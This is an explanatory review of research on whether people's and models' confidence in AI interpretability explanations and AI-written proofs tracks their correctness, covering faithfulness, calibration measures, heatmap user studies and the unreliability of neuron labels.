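# How reviewers judge AI-written explanations and proofs, and whether their confidence tracks correctness

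## What does a reviewer judge, and when does confidence track correctness?

People and AI models increasingly have to judge explanations of how an AI system works and AI-written mathematical proofs, both of which are hard to check. A reviewer is any person or model that makes such a judgement. A referee is a human expert who reviews a mathematical text, and a model judge is an AI model that grades a text by a person or another model. Reviewers seldom have the right answer in front of them, so they go by how the text reads, how well they can follow it and how sure they feel at the end. Researchers who study reviewing want to know how often those impressions agree with the truth.

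### Explanations and proofs

An interpretability explanation is a statement or picture meant to show why an AI model gives an output or what one of its internal parts does. A common form is the heatmap, which colours each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a moment in a recording) according to how much it contributed to the model's output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed participants a jagged curve with one stretch shaded and asked which of two classes an AI would put the curve in. The shading is a claim that the AI's decision depended on that stretch.

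An explanation can also be a sentence about one unit inside a language model, such as "this unit responds to the names of months". A unit is one of the many numbers the network computes for each word of its input. If the explanation is right, the unit's value should rise when "March" is the month but not when "march" is a verb.

A proof is an argument that derives a statement from accepted premises by steps a competent reader can check. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced a 166-page manuscript. A single wrong symbol can invalidate a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a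 blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that OpenAI released 722 more mathematics papers in October and that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of them.

### Correct, convincing, understood

A reviewer can judge whether an explanation is correct, whether it is convincing, and whether they understand it. In ordinary reading, a person makes all three judgments at once, and a single rating such as "good explanation" combines them.

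An explanation is correct if it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions: faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Suppose a model sorts photographs of animals by their backgrounds. A heatmap that highlights the background is faithful, though most viewers will think it mistaken, while one that highlights the animal looks sensible but is false. Faithfulness concerns the model rather than the world, so an accurate explanation of a badly behaved model describes bad reasoning.

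*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with highlights that people drew, or by asking people directly. On the animal photographs, either method would probably favour the false heatmap. The risk is greater with explanations in prose, because a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce what people find reasonable, and nothing in that training ties its output to the model it is supposed to explain. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge will act on it.

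Faithfulness is also harder to measure than plausibility. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these rest on different assumptions and may measure different things. Some tests delete the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. Others measure how much the highlighted parts overlap with a region already known to matter. Baer and colleagues point out that the two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

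How convincing a proof looked used to be a better guide to whether it was correct. Weak mathematicians tended to write badly and stress the wrong things, so a referee could learn something from the prose alone. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that "AI has broken that signal" because AI-written proofs look professional whether or not they are correct.

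A reviewer can believe a proof and learn little from it, as the mathematicians who spoke to NPR did with the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the same fault in AI-written mathematics generally. Such writing often explains trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly, and it often lacks an overview that would help a reader decide whether the argument is worth the time. Polish can make this worse, because a proof with no signs of difficulty can be, in Tao's words, "easy to read and hard to learn from". Human authors usually leave such signs where they struggled, perhaps an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (a preparatory result), and these show the reader where to slow down.

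Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. A correct proof may establish something trivial, or may show that a theorem holds without showing why. They cite the topologist William Thurston on the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved with a massive computation. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubt about the result and arose because people wanted to understand it. Correctness is not necessary because mistakes can lead to important mathematics. Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 was full of errors, and one false claim in it led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century.

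The argument against necessity is the weaker of the two. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that "proof" is a success term, so a seriously flawed argument is at best a valuable attempt at one. They also grant that a theorem nobody understands can be useful, since others can derive further results from it. Both arguments still matter to reviewers, because a reader can learn a great deal from a wrong text and almost nothing from a correct one. The sense of having learned something is therefore poor evidence of correctness.

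The reception of the Riemann hypothesis proof in November 2026 shows how easily the question of whether a proof is correct gets confused with whether anyone understands it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted he was publishing a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that no human could claim to understand the document and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. Within a day of the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full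 confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), based on computer checks, and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. The two statements are compatible on understanding but conflict on correctness, the only question on which a computer check can decide between them.

"I understand it" can describe a feeling or an ability. A common test of the ability is forward simulation, in which a person uses an explanation to predict a model's output. In the study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted well but described the wrong rule when asked what the AI had used, so passing one test of understanding does not guarantee passing another.

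### Calibration and discrimination

Besides a verdict, a reviewer can give a probability, such as "I am 80% sure this proof is correct." If the reviewer is well calibrated, then over many proofs, about 80% of those rated at 80% turn out to be correct. A rating of 30% is a fairly confident rejection, and about 30% of the proofs with that rating should turn out to be correct.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct items from incorrect ones, regardless of its average level. Good calibration doesn't guarantee it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes models that are well calibrated on average but give right and wrong predictions the same confidence. The distinction also applies to people, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures both the calibration and the discrimination of human confidence.

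The Brier score combines them. It is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, which *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) writes as

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(p_k - o_k)^2$$

where *N* is the number of items, *p* is the stated probability that an item is correct, and *o* is 1 if the item is correct and 0 if it is not. Zero is perfect. Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive: a reviewer who gives 90% to a wrong proof pays 0.81, against 0.36 for one who gives it 60%.

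In a hypothetical set of 100 proofs, 60 are correct. Reviewer A is 90% sure that each proof is correct. A's squared error is 0.01 for each correct proof and 0.81 for each incorrect one, for an average of 0.33. Reviewer B is 80% sure of 60 proofs, of which 48 are correct, and 30% sure of the other 40, of which 12 are correct. B's squared errors total 48 × 0.04 + 12 × 0.64 + 12 × 0.49 + 28 × 0.09 = 18, for an average of 0.18. Someone who reads none of the proofs and always states the base rate of 60% averages 0.24, which is better than Reviewer A, who read them all.

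The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the share of correct items a reviewer would accept against the share of incorrect ones, as the confidence required for acceptance falls. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the area as a bet that a randomly drawn correct item has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The area is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect ranking. Reviewer B's 60 correct and 40 incorrect proofs make 2,400 pairs. The correct proof has the higher confidence in 1,344 of them, and 912 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 1,800 out of 2,400, or 0.75. The treatment of ties matters when reviewers use only a few confidence levels. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins, which would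 give Reviewer B 0.56 and Reviewer A zero.

The table adds Reviewer C, who is 99% sure of every correct proof and 95% sure of every incorrect one. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and the share correct at that confidence, weighted by the number of items at each confidence level.

| Reviewer | Stated probability | Brier score | Calibration gap | Area under the ROC curve |
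|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% for 60 proofs, 30% for 40 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Base rate only | 60% for all | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 99% if correct, 95% if not | 0.36 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

A reviewer who knows only the base rate of 60% would score 0.24 in the Brier column. Miscalibration adds to this score, and because A's confidence is 0.30 too high throughout, it adds 0.30 squared, or 0.09, for a total of 0.33. Discrimination reduces the score. B sorted the proofs into a group that is 80% correct and a group that is 30% correct, and the average squared distance of these shares from 60% is 0.06, which reduces B's score to 0.18.

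Reviewer C has the worst Brier score in the table but is the most useful of the four. C gives 99% to every correct proof and 95% to every incorrect one, so anyone who notices the pattern can tell them apart without error. Reviewer A gives every proof 90%, so relabelling A's scores can't separate correct proofs from incorrect ones. The best relabelling changes every 90% to 60%, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. This is one reason why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers the area under the curve for models' self-reported confidence, which is often off in scale but may still rank answers well.

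Calibration also depends on the set of items. If 90 of the 100 proofs in Reviewer A's set were correct, A would be perfectly calibrated with the same answers, despite still being unable to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. Measuring calibration takes many items. Reviewer B appears perfectly calibrated at 30% confidence because 12 of those 40 proofs were correct, but the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 16% to 44%.

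### Where the right answer comes from

All these scores need a ground truth, a right answer known independently of the reviewer. Researchers have several ways to get one, and each can go wrong.

Researchers can make up the data so that they know the correct explanation. Baer and colleagues built each curve from random wandering plus a peak or a valley that covered 15% of its length. A peak meant one class and a valley the other, so they knew exactly which region to shade and could shift the shading to overlap that region by 85%, 70% or 55%. The usual weakness of this approach is that a real model trained on such data may reach high accuracy by relying on something other than the planted feature, and an explanation that faithfully shows this would count as an error. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using the peak-or-valley rule in place of an AI model, which made the test somewhat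 less realistic.

Researchers can test explanation methods on a real network with a known mechanism, which they build in by setting the weights by hand or by training the network until it relies on a chosen rule. A trained network may still have other ways of producing the same output, in which case the chosen rule is only part of the correct explanation. A hand-built network avoids this problem, but it may be so much simpler than an ordinary language model that a method's success on it is weak evidence about harder cases.

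For mathematics, a grader can compare a proof with a reference solution. The First Proof project, which Tao describes, collects research problems whose contributors know a solution that has never appeared online, so an AI model cannot have copied it. But a reference may contain a mistake, and a grader who looks for its steps will mark some correct proofs as wrong because they take a different route. AI-written proofs are likely to take a different route. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each one cited, and found that proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs.

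Expert consensus is the traditional standard, but it is fallible. Weatherall and Wolfson note that even defenders of formal rigour accept that published proofs often contain errors. The greater danger in scoring reviewers is that the experts make the same mistakes as the reviewers. Suppose the 12 incorrect proofs that misled Reviewer B also misled the experts who wrote the answer key. The key would then list 72 proofs as correct, including all 60 that B rated at 80%. B's Brier score would improve from 0.18 to 0.11 and the area under the curve would rise from 0.75 to 0.92, although B would be no better a reviewer.

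Persuasive prose does not affect formal checking, in which a program checks every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. The checker can have bugs, and Xena mentions a past one in Lean. The formal theorem may also differ from the theorem people meant (a problem of statement fidelity). Even a sound check of the right statement may not cover the text under review. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code released alongside it and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code captures a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the computer check establishes the theorem but does not show whether the argument in the 166-page paper is correct.

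## Do people's ratings of an explanation reflect whether it is correct?

In experiments on explanations of single AI decisions, people rate correct explanations only somewhat higher than incorrect ones, and many say they understand a model whose behaviour they can't predict. Their confidence is a better sign of whether they have understood what an explanation states than of whether they have noticed what it leaves out.

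### Ratings of partly wrong heatmaps

Baer and colleagues could compare ratings with the truth because they knew the correct heatmap for every curve. They recruited 200 people in the UK and US, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned each person to see heatmaps that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants predicted the AI's class for 20 training curves, seeing the AI's actual answer after each one, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Each phase had equal numbers of curves from the two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time.

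Even a fully correct heatmap did not reveal the answer, because participants still had to work out the peak-or-valley rule. They could hardly do this without the heatmap, since the curve's random fluctuations produced other peaks and valleys of about the same size. Shifting the shading did not change its colours or smoothness, so participants could not recognise a bad heatmap by its appearance.

After the test, participants also described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used. Some named the true rule, and others wrote only about the highlighted areas without mentioning any feature of the curve.

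| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the true rule | Described only the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 | 1 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 | 7 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 | 9 |

Accuracy fell as the heatmaps' correctness dropped from 100% to 70%, then levelled off. Between 70% and 55%, it fell by only .019, and the researchers could rule out a drop as large as .10, or two extra mistakes in 20. This suggests a threshold below which making a heatmap worse changes accuracy little, but the data do not show exactly where it is. Accuracy was .066 lower at 85% than at 100%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017, so a small error in a heatmap may reduce accuracy considerably or not at all.

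The averages combine people who learned to predict the AI with people who did not. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves, while many of the others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Worse heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. During training, the group with fully correct heatmaps was clearly above chance by the seventh curve, while no other group ever got clearly above chance.

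Ratings fell much less than accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% agreed, respectively. That is about 38 of the 98 people in those two conditions, of whom only six could name the rule.

The rating only weakly distinguished people who had seen the fully correct heatmaps from people who had seen the 55% correct ones. Reduced to yes or no, it had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.61, where chance is 0.5. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality, though, and so had nothing to compare them with.

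Participants rated five statements about the explanations. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83), which suggests they mostly reflected one general impression. Averaged across conditions, no rating correlated with prediction accuracy above .24. The correlations were between .28 and .43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, and most were close to zero in the other conditions.

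Part of that drop is a statistical artefact. Pure guessing on 20 curves would give a standard deviation of about .11, so most of the differences in accuracy between participants at 70% and 55% correctness were probably luck, which people could not have known to reflect in their ratings. Luck does not explain the result at 85%, where accuracy varied far more than chance would produce and some people predicted very well, but ratings were still mostly unrelated to accuracy. In the fully correct condition, the researchers also compared people by performance. Ratings correlated with accuracy at .21 to .33 among those who predicted at least 16 curves correctly, and at −.15 to .10 among the rest. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups are small and splitting people by accuracy weakens correlations with accuracy in both groups.

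Most people who named the true rule also predicted accurately, but so did many who didn't name it. Of the 14 people who named the true rule after seeing fully correct heatmaps, 12 predicted accurately. Another 11 people predicted accurately, though nine of them named a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of what the AI was doing, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. A single open question can't distinguish these possibilities.

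Baer and colleagues list several limits of their experiment. They tested only one kind of heatmap error, a sideways shift, but real heatmap methods can be noisy or biased in other ways. Their AI used a simple rule and was always right, so they did not test correct explanations of a model that reasons badly. They also had no group without heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether a bad heatmap is merely useless or does harm by drawing attention to the wrong place.

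### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People often want an explanation to help them decide whether to believe a model's prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of image classifiers help with this, in 19 small studies of 50 crowd workers each. Of the four explanation methods tested, GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of an image to patches of earlier images that the model treats as typical of a class. The studies compared participants' judgments with whether the model had classified the image correctly, not with whether the explanation was faithful. Class names were hidden so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

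In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they leaned towards believing the prediction. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve calculated from each pair of percentages, counting ties as half.

| Explanation and images | Believed when the model was right | Believed when the model was wrong | Area under the ROC curve |
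|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.53 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.59 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.60 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.52 |
| GradCAM, varied objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.58 |
| BagNet, varied objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.51 |

In every study, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They believed a somewhat larger share of the right ones and were slightly more confident in them on average, so the explanations differed in some way that people could detect. But the differences in belief and confidence were too small to help someone much in deciding whether to trust a particular prediction.

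People did better when they could compare predictions and their explanations. In a second task, they saw four possible predictions for one image, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the model had classified a bird correctly, participants found the right answer 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. This was a large improvement for GradCAM, which had been nearly useless for judging birds one at a time.

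But participants may have been identifying the model's prediction rather than the correct class. When the model was wrong about a bird, people with GradCAM heatmaps chose the true class only 26.4% of the time. When asked which class the model had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps gave them some idea of what the model had predicted but almost none of whether it was right. An explanation can faithfully represent a mistaken prediction, so this is not necessarily a fault in the heatmaps. But it does mean that readers should not treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the prediction is correct.

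Participants nevertheless valued explanations highly. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared their participants with chance rather than with people who had no explanation. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, included a group without explanations, and that group performed better. They showed crowd workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, together with the correct label, and asked which wrong label the classifier had chosen. The workers picked from five options, four of them drawn at random from the classifier's other labels. The group with explanations also saw five heatmaps of the image, made by three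 methods.

In the first experiment, workers correctly identified the wrong label 81% of the time without heatmaps and 73% of the time with them. Each group saw different photographs, and most workers took part in both groups. A stricter second experiment used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions, and no worker took part in both. Accuracy again fell with the heatmaps, from 73% to 63%.

The heatmaps did the most harm when the classifier had mistaken one thing for a similar-looking one (accuracy fell from 84% to 66% in the second experiment) and when it had relied on the background (59% to 41%), as in labelling a bathroom photograph "shower curtain" when there is no curtain in it. When the classifier had used only part of an object, or had chosen the wrong object among several, accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps in both experiments, but the difference was not statistically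 significant.

A worker can often guess a lookalike error by asking what the object resembles, without understanding the classifier. The heatmaps may have distracted workers from this strategy. Shen and Huang suggest instead that the heatmaps may have been unfaithful, especially on images the classifier got wrong, or that the format may not convey enough. Unlike Baer and colleagues, they had no correct heatmap for comparison, so they could not tell which of these reasons was right. They also did not collect ratings, so their result shows only that any workers who thought the heatmaps were helping them would, on average, have been mistaken.

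Other explanations can help with the same kind of task. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people identify birds with the help of an AI. Participants saw either heatmap-style highlighting, two similar images from the AI's training data, both, or no explanation. In one part of the study, participants used the explanations to guess which species the AI had suggested. When the AI was wrong and both similar images showed the species it had suggested, people who saw those images guessed correctly 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only highlighting.

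The quality of the explanation mattered, which fits what Baer and colleagues found. When the AI was right but only one of the two images showed the species it had suggested, people with images did 29.1 points worse than people with highlighting. Both estimates have margins of error of more than 20 points, because participants judged only four birds in this part and each combination of conditions used only one picture. The researchers doubt the test measured understanding, since someone can match a bird to two similar birds without knowing why the AI grouped them.

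In the other part of the study, participants named each bird, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. When the AI was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it 88.8% of the time with no explanation, 79.3% of the time with similar images and 72.7% of the time with images and highlighting together. So the explanations that made the AI's wrong answers easiest to predict also made people more likely to adopt those answers. Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale before and after the advice. It rose by about 0.2 points in all four groups, so the explanations made no visible difference to how sure people were.

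### Confidence about things an explanation never said

So far the fault has been in the explanation or in the model's prediction. A reader can also take a false belief from an explanation that is entirely correct. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for this with two models simple enough to explain exactly, a decision tree and a logistic regression, which predicted a person's risk of disease from biomarkers such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Two hundred people saw four types of explanation:

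- a bar chart of how important each biomarker was to the model overall;
- a map showing how one person's prediction would change with two of the biomarkers;
- a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would have produced a better result;
- the structure of the model itself.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it gave enough information to judge and one that it did not. They answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The bar chart, for example, shows the size of each biomarker's influence but not its direction, so participants could infer which biomarker matters most but not whether a higher BMI would raise or lower the predicted risk.

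When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model's structure. When it didn't, they did best with the counterfactual, but were right only 39% of the time, barely better than guessing among the three answers. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

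Confidence was a useful guide to correctness only for statements that the explanations settled. For all four types of explanation, people who judged those statements correctly were more confident than people who got them wrong. For statements the explanations left open, people who got them wrong were more confident. The difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the model's structure but not for the other two types.

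If the confidence scores are read as probabilities, participants were also much more overconfident on the open statements, which covered what the explanations left out. Their average confidence was 72 on the settled statements, where their accuracy was 64%, and 67 on the open statements, where their accuracy was below 39%.

Some of these mistakes may have come from general knowledge. Someone who believes that a high BMI is bad for health will probably agree that raising it would increase the predicted risk, whatever the chart shows. The result is still relevant, because ordinary readers of explanations do the same thing, but it is less clear that the explanation produced the false belief. Readers may have failed to notice that the explanation had no bearing on what they already thought.

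Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations that are easiest to understand are also the most likely to mislead. People rated the bar chart and the map as easier than the other two explanations and were better at judging what these two stated, so the ratings of ease matched one kind of understanding. The claim that they were also more misleading has less support, because only the counterfactual explanation differed reliably from the one showing the model's structure on the open statements, and the study compared just four explanations, each with its own questions. A safer conclusion is that people can understand what an explanation states and still read too much into it, since participants who did well on the settled statements did no better than others on the open ones.

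Two papers from 2026 also compare stated confidence with accuracy, and their results differ. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions about cases from a census dataset and a student dataset under four explanation conditions. Their confidence rose with their accuracy, more steeply for the census data. The paper calls this calibration, though this slope is closer to discrimination. The researchers detected no substantial effect of explanation type. How well participants' confidence tracked their accuracy seems to have depended more on the subject of the decision than on how the explanation was written.

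*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports the opposite relationship, with judgments at confidence level 3 right more often than those at level 4. The rates were 39% and 34% without earlier exposure to narrative explanations, and 48% and 35% with it. The analysis lists GPT-4o as a judge, so this is not straightforward evidence about people. The five-point gap without exposure, between groups of 46 and 62 judgments, could easily be chance. The larger gap with exposure is harder to dismiss, but exposure did not change the relationship to a statistically significant degree.

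### Self-rated understanding before and after a test

People often don't realize how little they understand something until they have to use what they know. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people lowered their estimates of how well they understood everyday devices and natural phenomena, such as crossbows and tides, after trying to explain them. The illusion is stronger for causal systems than for facts or procedures. An explanation of the tides has no obvious point at which it is complete, so gaps in it are harder to notice than a forgotten capital city.

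Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read explanations of AI decisions. Participants played private lenders on a website where an AI predicted whether borrowers would default. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, in which each piece of information about a borrower was shaded by how much it contributed to their predicted risk. The researchers observed 40 people using the table, then ran the study with 107 crowd workers. Participants felt they understood the AI less well once the researchers examined that understanding.

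Explanations of single decisions seem especially likely to create the illusion. Each one is easy to read, but it covers only one case, and the reader has to generalise to the whole model. The lending model combined 100 decision trees, so the effect of one fact about a borrower could depend on the others. A poor credit history might count heavily against one borrower and hardly matter for another. Someone who has seen the shading for a few borrowers knows which facts the model uses and may mistake this for knowing how it uses them.

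Kim and colleagues found a partly similar result in their image studies. Participants rated their own understanding of the explanation method three times, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average was 3.7 after they read a description of the method, 3.8 after they did the task, and 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several people said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

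In the image studies, doing the task was not enough to make people doubt themselves, and their ratings fell only when they saw their results. In the lending study, taking an examination was enough. Choosing among pictures may let people stay vague about how the method works, while other kinds of test force them to commit to an account and notice its gaps. The fall in the image studies was also small, about a third of a standard deviation, and the researchers think disappointment may have caused it, so the lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Both the image and lending studies show that people tend to give higher ratings before any test than they do later.

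### From crowd workers to experts

Most of these participants were crowd workers who had little technical knowledge and spent only a few minutes on the task. In the image studies, their average experience of machine learning was between having heard of it and knowing the basics, and sessions lasted about 7 to 14 minutes. Of the participants who judged statements about disease risk, 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning algorithms. The median participant in the study by Baer and colleagues finished in just over 12 minutes.

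Such participants are a good choice for some purposes. Because they knew nothing about the curves, any success in predicting the AI had to come from the heatmaps, whereas experts could also have drawn on background knowledge. The results also show that educated adults who passed a comprehension check on the task can have a sense of understanding without being able to predict the AI. Anyone who treats an expert's rating as evidence of correctness therefore needs a reason to think that experts are different.

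Experts may well differ from non-experts, but the size and even the direction of the difference seem to depend on the task. Baer and colleagues report that in a bird identification study by Morrison and colleagues, incorrect explanations lowered accuracy particularly among non-experts. But Casolin and colleagues note that in the same study, experts were more easily misled when the AI was wrong and similar images correctly illustrated its wrong answer. Expertise may help people reject an explanation that clashes with what they see, but also make them easier to mislead with one that fits the AI's mistake well.

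Technical knowledge of AI does not fully protect people either. Chromik and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in data and models. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, lay participants with more education did better on both the settled and the open statements, but the study included too few people who knew machine learning well to show what effect that knowledge has.

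The experiments also leave out much of what an expert would do. Participants who judged the curves or the bird photographs saw fixed explanations and could not change an input and check whether the model's output changed. A researcher who doubts a heatmap can delete the highlighted part and run the model again, and may spend days on one case rather than seconds. The crowd studies are therefore weak evidence of how often experts would be wrong after a proper investigation. They are more relevant to the common case where an expert looks at an explanation, finds that it makes sense and moves on. Kim and colleagues recommend testing explanations with the people who would use them, such as bird experts for a bird classifier.

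## How often are convincing accounts of a language model's internals wrong?

A heatmap explains a single decision, but researchers also want to know what each part of a language model does in general. They usually describe this with a short label, such as "days of the week". These labels are easy to believe and often wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the best-scoring labels for parts of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. On average, a part responded to 64% of the phrases its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the phrases the part responded to.

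### Labelling neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network of basic units called neurons. Researchers call a neuron's value on a token its activation, and say the neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. Many neurons fire on several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are combinations of neurons that they hope each stand for a single concept. To find features, they usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a set of features, often tens of thousands, and uses a few of them at a time to rebuild the model's activations.

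To label a neuron or feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, collect the passages where it fires most strongly, and ask a person or another model what those passages have in common. For *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write the labels. According to Huang and colleagues, 300,000 GPT-2 XL neurons were labelled this way. The research group EleutherAI has since estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, down from about $200,000 with earlier methods. People can check only a small sample of that many labels by hand.

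Researchers also use the labels to draw conclusions about the world, and those conclusions are wrong if the labels are wrong. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work in which a feature labelled "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted how much readers engaged with news stories.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

A neuron's strongest examples are a selected sample, so a label based on them can be too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on song titles and weakly on anything in quotation marks. Its top ten passages will all contain song titles, so "song titles" will seem the obvious label, even though most of the passages that make the neuron fire have nothing to do with music. Some labelling methods now include weaker examples for this reason. The method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives the labelling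 model the 10 strongest passages and 5 more from a weighted random draw.

An explanation of what a neuron responds to can also depend on which collection of texts is used. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Among Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who saw only one collection would have reached a clear and confident answer that the other two contradicted.

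To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four collections and had two annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

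| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in randomly drawn sentences, so the patterns they found in the top examples were real. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top examples is almost no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. Each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

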